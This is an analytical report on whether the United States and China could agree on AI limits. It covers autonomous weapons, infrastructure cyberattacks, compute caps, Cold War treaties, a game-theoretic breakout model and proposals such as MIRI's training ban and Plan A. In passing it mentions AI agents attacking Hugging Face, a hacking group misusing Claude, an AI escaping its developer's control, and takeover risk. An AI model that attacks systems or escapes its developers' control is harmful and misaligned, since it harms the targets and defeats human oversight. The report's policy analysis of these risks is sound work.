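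China expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to consider one, while the United States hesitated over anything binding, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage. This may mean China expects to lose less from a treaty than the United States does. But Beijing could also sound agreeable at little risk while Russia and the United States were obstructing a treaty, so its votes and speeches are weak evidence of what it would sign.

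The American delegates said in Geneva that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons in Shenzhen that week. Their remark, which Antena 3 also reports, slightly supports Bessent's account, although it too comes from the American side.

### How a war over Taiwan changes the burden

The most likely cause of a war between the two countries is a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan by force, and American plans for that war rely heavily on autonomous systems. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the region, said in 2024 that he wanted to fill the Taiwan Strait with unmanned weapons to delay an invasion until more forces arrived. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that on September 30, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

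Autonomy is valuable in such a war because both sides would jam radio signals, and a drone that needs a person's approval is useless once it loses contact. Taiwan is about 100 miles from the Chinese coast and thousands of miles from the United States, so American forces would depend more than Chinese forces on long-distance communication links, which China could disrupt.

Suppose each country launches 1,000 drones, and jamming cuts off contact with 70 percent of the American drones but only 40 percent of the Chinese ones, whose operators are closer. If the drones can attack on their own, each country can still use all 1,000. If a person must approve every strike, the United States can use only 300 and China 600, so the rule deprives the United States of 700 drones and China of 400.

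Limits on weapon uses would also burden China. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents do. A Chinese invasion fleet under attack from thousands of drones would also need automatic defenses. But China makes most of the world's small drones and could replace lost ones faster than the United States could, so a strict rule would probably still hurt the United States more.

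The answer depends largely on what the rule forbids. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly. A drone designed to sink landing ships might comply with both bans, in which case the American plan would remain mostly unchanged. The plan would be harder to carry out if China carried troops on civilian ferries, as it has practiced doing, because the drone would have to tell a ferry full of soldiers from one full of passengers.

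The burden of a ban on autonomous weapons depends more on geography and on how many drones each country can build than on the gap in compute, because a drone can recognize a ship with a small onboard chip. A treaty could therefore burden one country more than the other even if both had equal computing power.

Either country would find it hard to detect a breach. The same drone can wait for human approval to attack on one flight and attack without it on the next, and the difference may be a software setting. Anews points out that public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack. Drones also fall in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where inspections close enough to catch cheating would reveal too much other information.

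Even an honest military could obey a rule requiring human approval while exercising little human judgment. Antena 3 reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there, and that AI helped to identify targets. If one team had approved all of them in 24 hours, it would have had about 86 seconds for each. The real figure is surely higher because the military has many teams. But a treaty that required only "human involvement" would not specify how long a person must spend reviewing each target. Liao warns that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

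Domestic law could make the rule bind the United States more tightly than China. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability in the American military, but Congress has not passed them. If it did, Beijing could read the law and follow disputes about it in court and in Congress. China could issue similar orders to its forces and withdraw them without announcing it publicly.

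### Cyberattacks on power and water

A limit on AI-enabled cyberattacks could forbid each country from attacking the other's critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water supplies and hospitals. The rule would have to protect these targets whatever tools the attacker used, because a rule that covered only AI would still allow human hackers to black out a city.

Both countries have already accepted a similar limit on paper. In 2015 a UN group of experts that included Americans and Chinese agreed that, in peacetime, no country should knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure through computer networks. Since 2023 the US government has accused a group of Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, of breaking into American power, water and communication systems to prepare for sabotage in a future conflict. China denies it. If the accusation is true, the norm didn't stop the preparation,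 and China could argue that the hackers never broke it, because they hadn't damaged anything.

The leader in AI models would probably give up more offensive power. McGuire says the hacking capabilities of AI models double every four months and that China is eight months behind. On those figures, the American advantage is two doublings, or fourfold. This is only a rough guide, because a model that scores four times as high on a hacking test won't necessarily do four times the damage. The joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 also found the Chinese model well behind in cyber capabilities.

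The United States also has a lot to protect. Private companies run most of its infrastructure, often on old software, and China may already have access to some of it. If an agreement kept Chinese hackers out, it would be worth giving up some American options. The United States could therefore accept this restriction even though it would give up more than China, whereas it could not accept a cap whose main effect is to let China catch up.

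Bessent would rather rely on American companies staying ahead, which he told CNBC is the best defense. He also said that any attack that uses AI comes from "dangerous" Chinese models, but American models have been used in attacks too. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. Bessent's preference for defense still fits a use restriction quite well, because American companies could keep building better models and using them to find and repair flaws. Only attacks on the listed targets would be forbidden.

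The harder problem is attribution, or working out who carried out an attack. The cause of a blackout may not be obvious, and investigators would have to decide whether the attacker was a government, a criminal gang, or an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control. Attackers can route their traffic through computers in other countries and copy each other's methods. Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign because the hackers were using its service. If they had downloaded an open model and run it on their own machines, no company would have been able to notice.

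This uncertainty weakens the agreement for both countries. A government that expects to escape blame has less reason to comply, and one that suffers an accident may wrongly accuse its rival and retaliate. The new incident channel could help prevent false accusations if the government whose company caused the accident admitted it quickly.

### What a use restriction leaves out

In the earlier example, every cap on compute holdings left the leader with 100 units instead of 400. A use restriction takes no chips from either country. The two governments have therefore been able to agree on human control while rejecting limits on development. In September 2026 Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two months later, by Bessent's account,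 he agreed with Xi to keep humans in military decisions, which was consistent with his earlier position.

Trump went a little further on November 20, when he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), he did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. Frudd reports that Trump also told Fox News he would accept reasonable rules but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition would rule out almost any cap on chips that affected American companies.

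Use restrictions are also easier to sign because governments usually demand less proof of compliance. Neither the 2024 statement nor the understanding reached in Shenzhen came with any announced method of checking. This spares China the exposure that inspections would bring, but it makes the rules only as reliable as each country's interest in keeping them. That interest is strong for nuclear launch decisions, but in a losing battle over Taiwan, a commander whose radios were jammed would have a strong reason to let drones attack by themselves.

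The larger drawback of use restrictions is that they don't slow the build-up of compute. If both countries obeyed all three restrictions discussed here, they could still train models of any size and run as many copies as their chips allowed. A rule for military commanders also doesn't restrain a system that its developer can't control. No government ordered the attack on Hugging Face, so a promise by governments not to order such attacks would not have prevented it.

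Modest rules can still prevent particular accidents. During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships harassed each other at sea, sometimes closely enough to collide. In 1972 the two countries agreed on rules of conduct, such as keeping a safe distance and not simulating attacks, and their navies then met every year to review complaints. The agreement didn't limit the number of ships, and both navies went on building them, but serious incidents became less common. Each crew could see what the other was doing, an advantage that most AI rules lack.

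An error in a nuclear warning system would be far worse than a collision. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alert to be a false alarm and reported it as one. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds. A program designed to pass on every alert above a set level of confidence would have sent Moscow a report that an attack had begun.

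The 2024 statement would keep a person in charge of the decision after such a warning, but it would let either country automate Petrov's job. A rule protecting his role would slow both countries somewhat without reducing either's compute. It would also be close to the UN text on nuclear command systems that the United States voted against in 2025, so Washington would have to decide whether it objected to the idea or only to that resolution. Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Republic World's *Russia, China, US Adopt 'Declaration Towards Peace', Commit To Nuclear Risk Reduction*. The United States and China could discuss the rule there.

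## Is an agreement easier to reach while the gap is wide or after it narrows?

An agreement is probably easier to reach after the gap narrows, although a wide gap makes it easier to keep. When two countries are far apart in computing power, any cap on compute either erodes the leader's advantage or makes it permanent, so one of them has a strong reason to refuse. But a country that is far behind would need a long time to catch up by cheating, which gives the leader longer to notice and respond.

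People who emphasize how hard it is to get rivals to sign an agreement expect them to accept limits only near parity. China has taken this position on nuclear weapons. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, said China would be happy to join talks with the United States and Russia if the United States first came down to China's level. This amounted to a refusal, because the American arsenal was many times larger.

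### What changed between 1964 and 1972

The Cold War offers a partial test, because Washington proposed limits on long-range nuclear weapons both when it was far ahead and when it was not. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze the number and characteristics of their long-range missiles, bombers and missile defenses, with inspectors to check. The United States had about 830 land-based intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 200 or so, and roughly three times as many long-range bombers. Moscow rejected the proposal, complaining of inspection without disarmament.

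The Soviet Union then built missiles quickly, while the United States stopped adding launchers in 1967. By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, the two countries had about the same number of land-based missiles. In May 1972 they signed the first SALT agreements, which included the missile-defense treaty and a five-year freeze on launchers for offensive missiles.

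| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles in 1964 | about 830 | about 200 |
| Land-based launchers allowed in 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers allowed in 1972 | 710 | 950 |
| Long-range bombers in 1972 (no limit) | about 450 | about 150 |

Each country had to retire older launchers to reach its submarine maximum, so the overall totals were 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the smaller number because the agreement did not limit its advantages in bombers and in missiles with several warheads, which the Americans had started deploying and the Soviets had not. It also gave up little, because it had no plans to build more launchers during the five years.

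Many senators still disliked the numbers. In September 1972 the Senate voted 56 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson, which asked that any future treaty allow the United States at least as many long-range forces as the Soviet Union. President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev did this two years later at Vladivostok, when they agreed to limit each country to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers.

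This history fits the parity argument fairly well. The Soviet Union refused a freeze when it was about four to one behind in land-based missiles and accepted one after it caught up. But the parity was a rough balance of different strengths, and politicians found even that hard to defend once the published numbers were unequal. An AI agreement that gave the United States a million chips and China 300,000 would be hard to defend in Beijing for the same reason, whatever China received in exchange.

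### Parity or better satellites?

Satellites had also improved, and Coe and Vaynman credit that change rather than parity, because a country that can detect cheating from outside doesn't need inspectors.

American satellites had photographed Soviet missile sites since 1960, but the photographs showed little about missile characteristics or factory output, and Johnson's freeze would have had to cover both. By 1972 satellites took far more detailed pictures, and the negotiators had settled on limiting launchers, such as missile silos, which take many months to build and stay in place. The agreement relied on each country's own satellites to check compliance, and each country promised not to obstruct the other's.

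Since parity and better satellites arrived in the same few years, the 1972 agreement can't show which mattered more. Two other cases help to separate them:

- In 1963 the two countries banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, although the United States was far ahead in missiles. Outsiders could detect such tests. The treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, because the two could not agree on inspections. This favors the satellite explanation, although a partial test ban did not fix how many weapons either country could have.
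- In 1971, when satellites were already good enough, Moscow refused the American request for more missile-defense bases than the Soviet Union would get. Monitoring can't explain that refusal, but a demand for equal treatment can.

To agree on limiting launchers, the United States and the Soviet Union probably needed both satellites good enough to verify the limit and rough parity, which made its terms bearable. This is discouraging for a cap on compute, because neither condition holds today. Even if China caught up with the United States, satellites still could not count the chips inside a building.

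### How a gap buys time

The case for reaching an agreement while the gap is wide depends on what happens after a breakout, when one country abandons the limit to gain a lead. The other country has a response window, the time in which it can detect the breakout and respond before losing its position. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long that window would be and how much monitoring it would require.

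In his model, both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind when the pause begins. If it secretly resumes work, it catches up with the still-paused leader in 12 months, because copying initially supplies 81 percent of its progress. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the follower approaches the leader. Near the end, the follower has to rely mostly on its own research, which is slow.

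Gan then assigns each country a value for every outcome:

| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival never responds | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

The values combine the benefits of surviving and controlling the technology with the chance of catastrophe and the cost of development. For example, survival is worth 1 and full control is worth 4. If both countries pause, they split control equally, so each stands to gain 1 + 2, or 3. With a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and a cost of 0.2, pausing is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country.

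Both countries do better by pausing than by racing, but each would do best if it alone broke out. A working agreement therefore has to satisfy two conditions:

- Monitoring must be at least the temptation to cheat divided by the response window. Otherwise cheating pays.
- Monitoring must be at most the gain from cooperating divided by the cost of monitoring. Otherwise one country would rather race than pay for it.

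Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times a month it would detect an ongoing breakout. The temptation is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0), or 0.383. Dividing this by a window of 12 months gives a minimum monitoring level of about 0.032. The gain from cooperating is 2.5 − 1.0, or 1.5, and each unit of monitoring subtracts 27 from that gain, so the maximum level is 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The agreement can start because the minimum is below the maximum.

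This minimum gives only a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time. That is enough to deter a country that cares only about its average payoff, because getting caught reduces the payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, and few governments would feel safe with those odds.

The agreement also becomes harder to keep over time. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause and double their compute every six months, so a later breakout is faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. At month 18.9 the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, which is too short for both conditions to hold. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, and if monitoring cost twice as much, cooperation could not begin.

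The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a joint US–China pause from 2035 to 2040. Based on Gan's main figures, the pause would fail in its second year unless monitoring became cheaper or the two countries added other safeguards.

The window shrinks because compute grows, so an agreement that also froze both countries' chips would stop it from shrinking. An equal ceiling on chips would do so only once China reached the ceiling.

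### What happens when the follower has more compute

If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind in capability, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.0. Deterring a breakout would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries could not start to cooperate at the baseline cost, but they could at half that cost.

The equal-compute case also assumes that the follower relies entirely on its own research instead of copying the leader, so this comparison doesn't show the effect of compute alone. Gan gives a formula for such a follower at other compute ratios, which we can use to isolate that effect. The table keeps the six-month lag and the baseline values and costs.

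| Leader's compute advantage | Follower's catch-up time at the start | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 11.3 months | Month 11 |
| 5 to 1 | 8.7 months | Month 5 |
| 2 to 1 | 6.0 months | Cannot start |
| Equal | 4.4 months | Cannot start |

A real follower would also copy the leader, which would shorten all of these times, but a larger compute gap would still give the leader longer to react. A leader whose rival has a tenth of its compute has more than twice as long as one whose rival has an equal amount.

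When countries are level in both compute and capability, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. Gan finds that cooperation between them is possible only if a small lead is not decisive. If a decisive advantage required a lead of 12 months of progress, an agreement could last until month 12.4, but if six months were enough, the agreement could not start.

### The follower's share of the prize

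A wide gap also has a disadvantage in Gan's model, because the country behind gains less from an agreement. It expects to control only a small share of the technology if both countries race, and Gan assumes it would get the same share if both paused. A successful breakout, however, would still give it everything.

If the leader expects 55 percent of control instead of 50, the follower's temptation rises from 0.38 to 0.48. The follower then needs closer monitoring to keep it from cheating, and the last workable date for cooperation falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60 percent that date is month 2.9, and at 45 percent it is month 25.7.

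Gan doesn't connect the size of the gap to these shares, but a country with ten times as much compute would presumably expect more than half. If it expected 60 percent, the formula for a follower that copies nothing would give less than one month of cooperation, compared with the 11 months in the table. A wide gap helps only if the country behind still expects a reasonable share of what AI produces. An agreement could promise that share, but the country behind would have to believe the promise.

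### How far to trust the model

Gan wrote the paper alone, and nobody has yet tested his figures independently. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and says he checked all of its output. The two conditions follow clearly from his assumptions. The dates are much less reliable, because he chose the payoffs himself and writes that "no evidence" guides the values of survival and control.

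The results also depend heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe if both countries race, which is 40 percent in the main case. Gan tries 80 percent, the risk implied by the scenario he uses for the rest of the model. At that level, the leader would at first rather let a cheater win than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond isn't credible. Cooperation works only between month 6.1 and month 10.4, after safety research has made a race more survivable. When he lowers the risk to 28 percent, a pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost as soon as it begins.

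He also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is a victory in itself. In his main case, a follower that breaks the pause on the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts when the 36-month pause expires and still reaches the most advanced AI first. If only the final result mattered, the follower would have little to gain from cheating.

Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but not the harm to security from revealing weaknesses to inspectors. This is the most important omission for China, and the harm is central to Coe and Vaynman's argument. We can roughly gauge its effect by adding it to the monitoring cost. In the main case, raising the follower's cost by about three quarters is enough to prevent an agreement from starting. The harm would probably be greatest while China was far behind and depended on foreign memory and smuggled chips, so it could cancel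 much of the advantage of a long response window.

### Would the leader use its lead to slow down?

A leader with time to spare might also slow down without an agreement. Gan estimates that the leader could pause alone for 12 months before the follower overtook it. If the leader spent that time on safety research, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 80 percent to 29 percent, compared with 27 percent for a joint pause of the same length. An agreement would help mainly after the first 12 months, because a joint pause could continue for 24 months and reduce the risk to 7 percent.

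These figures apply only if the first country to build the most advanced AI can end the danger from its rival's program. Otherwise, the risk is 94 percent after the leader pauses alone and 79 percent after the 24-month joint pause. The leader's pause does little good if the follower still builds a dangerous system.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down alone and probably stay ahead. Chinese companies depend on following American work closely, so if American companies held back each new model for six months of safety testing, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer to learn from it. Limits on the compute that American companies could use would shrink the lead, but the article argues that they probably wouldn't eliminate it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly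 argues that ordinary safety rules would cost only 1 or 2 percent, while the United States has a tenfold advantage in compute.

If they are right, the US lead weakens one reason for Washington to seek an agreement, because Washington can get some extra safety without asking Beijing for anything.

Amodei has made the best-known case for using a lead this way. In an earlier ChinaTalk interview, he suggested that a country two years ahead could spend six months of that lead on making its AI safe. He thought export controls were probably the best way to create such a lead, but admitted the plan might be futile.

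In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wants to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and says coordinated pacing could achieve this without giving up the American lead. The present lead is only about half a year, so the United States could not gain that much time just by using up its lead. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei also recognizes that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

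Amodei's solution is to increase the lead. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) quotes him as believing that restrictions on chips, chipmaking equipment and the copying of models would widen it significantly over the next three to five years. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was repeating a Global Times report. Coordination with China is the last of the three steps in Amodei's essay, although he says they need not happen strictly in order.

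The essay therefore proposes using the lead to make it safe for the United States and its allies to develop AI more slowly, and then trying to bring China in, rather than trading the lead for an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) is more explicit. He wants Washington to seek coordination with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls". He also calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, so he would not support the kind of agreement that Gan models.

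### Do export controls help or hurt?

One argument for export controls is that a wider lead would help an agreement by giving the United States more time to respond to cheating. Gan's results support this, but the effect is modest. He roughly represents hardware restrictions as a 25% cut in the speed of the follower's own research, which lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Protecting models and research secrets may therefore delay the follower more than denying it chips, though Gan doesn't estimate how hard either would be.

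The other claim is that controls give the United States leverage, because China would make concessions to escape them or to avoid falling further behind. Anthropic also expects a large American lead to make Chinese experts more willing to engage on AI safety.

The SALT talks suggest that a country can use a program its rival fears as leverage if it is willing to limit that program in return. Moscow feared the missile defenses that the United States was starting to build and wanted a treaty limiting defenses alone. Washington was willing to limit them but insisted on including offensive missiles, and in May 1971 the two governments agreed to negotiate both together.

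Export controls would give Washington the same kind of leverage only if it were prepared to relax them. Amodei isn't, and McGuire would tighten them first. If Beijing expects the controls to stay whatever it does, it gains nothing by making concessions. Washington also can't use the controls both to bargain and to protect its response window, because trading them away would shorten that window.

Critics go further and argue that controls destroy the trust an agreement needs. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reported, although the essay was one executive's opinion and not government policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with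 Chinese models, which gives it a commercial reason to want the restrictions.

Xiang is right that the two aims conflict from Beijing's point of view. McGuire and Amodei could reply that an agreement with a distrustful China is still possible if the United States can check compliance and has time to respond, since arms control has always been meant for countries that distrust each other. Still, export controls make inspections harder for Beijing to accept, because it would expect inspectors to look for smuggled chips and other gaps in the controls.

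The effect of export controls on China's dependence may matter more than their effect on trust. Washington has leverage only while Chinese companies need American technology. The controls encourage China to replace that technology, and Beijing has already kept hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong to push its companies toward Chinese chips. Washington still has some leverage because Chinese production is so small. But that leverage will probably shrink as Huawei gets more memory and better machines, so if Washington means to trade the controls for an agreement, it should not wait many years to offer the trade.

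The record so far doesn't support the strongest version of either claim. Years of controls have not led Beijing to offer any limit on its compute, but they haven't stopped it from talking. In September 2026, with the controls in force, it agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, and Xi met Trump in November on the day Washington's new restrictions on overseas data centers took effect.

Cheaper monitoring would help whether the gap stays wide or narrows. In Gan's model, halving its cost keeps an agreement going for about a year longer when the leader is well ahead, and makes one possible when the follower has equal compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants to preserve the American lead, but it also recommends using the present US–China dialogue to prepare ways of checking an agreement. That work would take time, and the two governments could start it without first accepting a limit.

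## What bargains could make unequal limits acceptable?

In 1922 Japan agreed to keep a smaller battle fleet than the United States or Britain, partly because it received a concession in return. An AI agreement with unequal limits would probably need a similar concession. But China most wants advanced chips and chipmaking machines from the United States, and these are also what the agreement would be meant to control.

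### Why Japan accepted a smaller fleet

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building more battleships than they could comfortably afford. Japan's navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget. The three countries met with France and Italy in Washington in November 1921. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) if Britain and Japan scrapped some of theirs.

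The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan's admirals had wanted 70 percent of the American total because they believed that an attacking fleet had to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender's. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, slightly too weak to attack, but at 60 percent it would be 1.67 times as strong. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables, so Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, knew that Japan would accept 60 percent if he held out for it.

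Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the ratio because he thought a building race against a much richer country would end worse. Japan also got a promise from the United States not to build new fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines or Guam. Britain made the same promise for Hong Kong, and Japan accepted similar limits on its outlying islands. The American fleet would therefore have no major base west of Hawaii, which is about 5,000 miles from Manila. Planners at the time estimated that a fleet lost about a tenth of its strength for every thousand miles it sailed from its base. By that rule, ten American ships would reach the Philippines with the strength of five and face six Japanese ships much closer to home.

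The treaty needed no inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers would expose a violation in time for the other signatories to respond. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials considered capital ships "easy to count and difficult to hide". A country could have made a ship slightly heavier than it declared, but the British Admiralty thought that small violations would not matter and that others would notice large ones.

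The bargain stopped working when Japan's aims changed. In 1930 a second treaty extended the limits to cruisers and smaller ships, and many Japanese officers thought their government had conceded too much. Japan seized Manchuria the following year and increasingly expected to clash with the United States over China. In 1934 it demanded an equal ceiling for all three fleets. The United States and Britain refused, Japan gave notice in December that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Kato had accepted a smaller fleet because he wanted to avoid war with the United States. Later governments were willing to risk war, so the promise about bases was no longer enough to make them accept a smaller fleet.

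### Was the treaty a mistake?

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, uses this history to argue against signing any AI treaty with China. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* says the countries that stayed in the naval treaty spent years planning their fleets around limits that Japan then abandoned. The paper also cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly broke soon after signing. The institute argues that each treaty restrained the countries that kept it and helped the country that didn't. It supports talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels, but no binding agreements.

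The naval case is weaker than the institute suggests. Coe and Vaynman point out that the treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, though other kinds of arming continued. Japan withdrew publicly, and the treaty required two years' notice. For much of the period Congress paid for fewer warships than the treaties allowed, so American budgets limited the navy at least as much as the treaties did. In 1940 Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70 percent, which Japan could not match. A leader with a much larger industry can recover from a rival's withdrawal if it notices in time.

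The promise about bases was harder to undo. It lapsed along with the ship limits, but the United States had still done little to strengthen Guam when Japan captured the island in December 1941. Congress was partly to blame because it refused in 1939 to fund work on Guam's harbor, but the concession kept affecting the military balance after the treaty that justified it had ended.

The institute also says that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", because a model's parameter count does not reliably track its abilities. This is a good objection to a treaty on models but a weaker one to a treaty on chips, which governments can count and rate by speed. Chips are, however, far easier to hide than battleships.

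The closest AI equivalent of the base clause would be a promise that made American compute less threatening without changing the number of chips, such as a promise not to sabotage Chinese data centers. This promise would be harder to verify than the base clause, because Japan could see whether anyone was building a fortress on Guam, but China could not see whether American hackers were preparing an attack.

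### A ban on large training runs

One of the strictest AI proposals gives China no special payment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that developers are on course to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. Four of its researchers have drafted a treaty to prevent this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would sort training runs by the number of operations they use:

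- above 10^24, the treaty would ban the run
- between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would need approval and monitoring
- below 10^22, the developer could go ahead freely.

The upper limit is low. The 10,000-chip cluster described at the start would reach it in about three days. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

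The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and almost five years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the rule on approval fairly easily but would struggle to break the ban. Because better algorithms could get around both limits, the draft also restricts some kinds of AI research.

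Both countries would face the same thresholds and share control of the council that governs the agreement, but their burdens would differ. American companies would lose more of their planned training, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks. China would give up more secrecy, because inspectors would have continuing access to nearly all of its AI chips, including any smuggled ones.

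The main reason for either government to accept the agreement would be fear of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify it, though they acknowledge that the political will is lacking. They add that a halt would reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and misuse, so some people might support it without fearing an AI takeover. If both governments saw the dangers this way, they would hardly need side payments, because each would want the limit for its own sake. If only one did, the other would gain very little from the draft agreement. Other countries might receive security or access to AI infrastructure for joining, but China would mainly receive an end to the race and a seat on the council.

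### What Plan A offers each country

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much more generous bargain. Its "Plan A", published in July 2026, is a recommendation written as a story in which an American president proposes joint regulation of AI and China agrees. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Larsen, a co-author, wants to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

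Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the deal would work:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down existing ones. The plan estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of them.
2. They move these chips to licensed data centers that the other country can audit.
3. From the early 2030s they allow more capable models, raising the permitted level at the same rate for both countries. Existing companies still train the models and sell access to them.
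4. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the most brilliant people and use those models to work on safety until about 2040.

Each country would supervise its own companies, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and there would be no global regulator. This might soften Kratsios's objection that talks must not drift toward global governance.

China would gain a great deal from Plan A. Companies would have to publish their new algorithms, so American developers would lose much of what keeps them ahead. China's share of the world's compute would also rise. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, says the plan starts with 80 percent of compute in the United States and 8 percent in China, and ends in 2040 with 35 and 20 percent. That would reduce the American advantage in compute from 10 to 1 to less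 than 2 to 1.

The United States would still have far more compute than before, because the plan lets the world's total grow about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040. If the world started with 100 units, the United States would go from 80 to 350,000 and China from 8 to 200,000. A US government that cared only about its own wealth would accept this, but one concerned about relative gains might not, because it would fear what China might do with 200,000 units.

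The AI Futures Project thinks China would accept an enforced tie in the AI race because its leaders would come to share the fear that AI was moving too fast, and because China was losing. The second reason depends on Beijing believing that it is losing. If Chinese leaders expected Huawei and cheap electricity to close the gap, they would have less reason to accept a tie, especially one that brought American auditors into China's data centers.

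### Why would either country stay?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the shared interest behind Plan A does not amount to a bargain. Both countries could fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should lead, who sets the limits and who gets the benefits. Washington would find it hardest to accept the terms that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that kept the American lead as containment.

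He also doubts that understanding the danger will change Chinese leaders' minds. They may already understand it and still prefer weaker AI that they fully control to better AI under a joint regime that would expose their research and constrain their military.

His main point is that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule, but it can't give that country a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. Japan's departure supports this, since Japan left even though everyone could count its battleships. Coe and Vaynman's model also supports it, because monitoring in the model deters cheating only if the cheater has rewards to lose.

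The people who wrote the scenario are not very optimistic either. Friedman reports that their individual estimates of the plan's chance of happening range from 3 to 15 percent, and that their analysis puts the chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years at about 48 percent. If the risk were constant, that would be a little over 6 percent a year.

Plan A proposes to enforce the deal by making each country's data centers vulnerable to the other. American data centers would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other country could destroy them, and the chips would stop working without regular coded messages from the rival. If either country cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centers and expect to lose its own in return.

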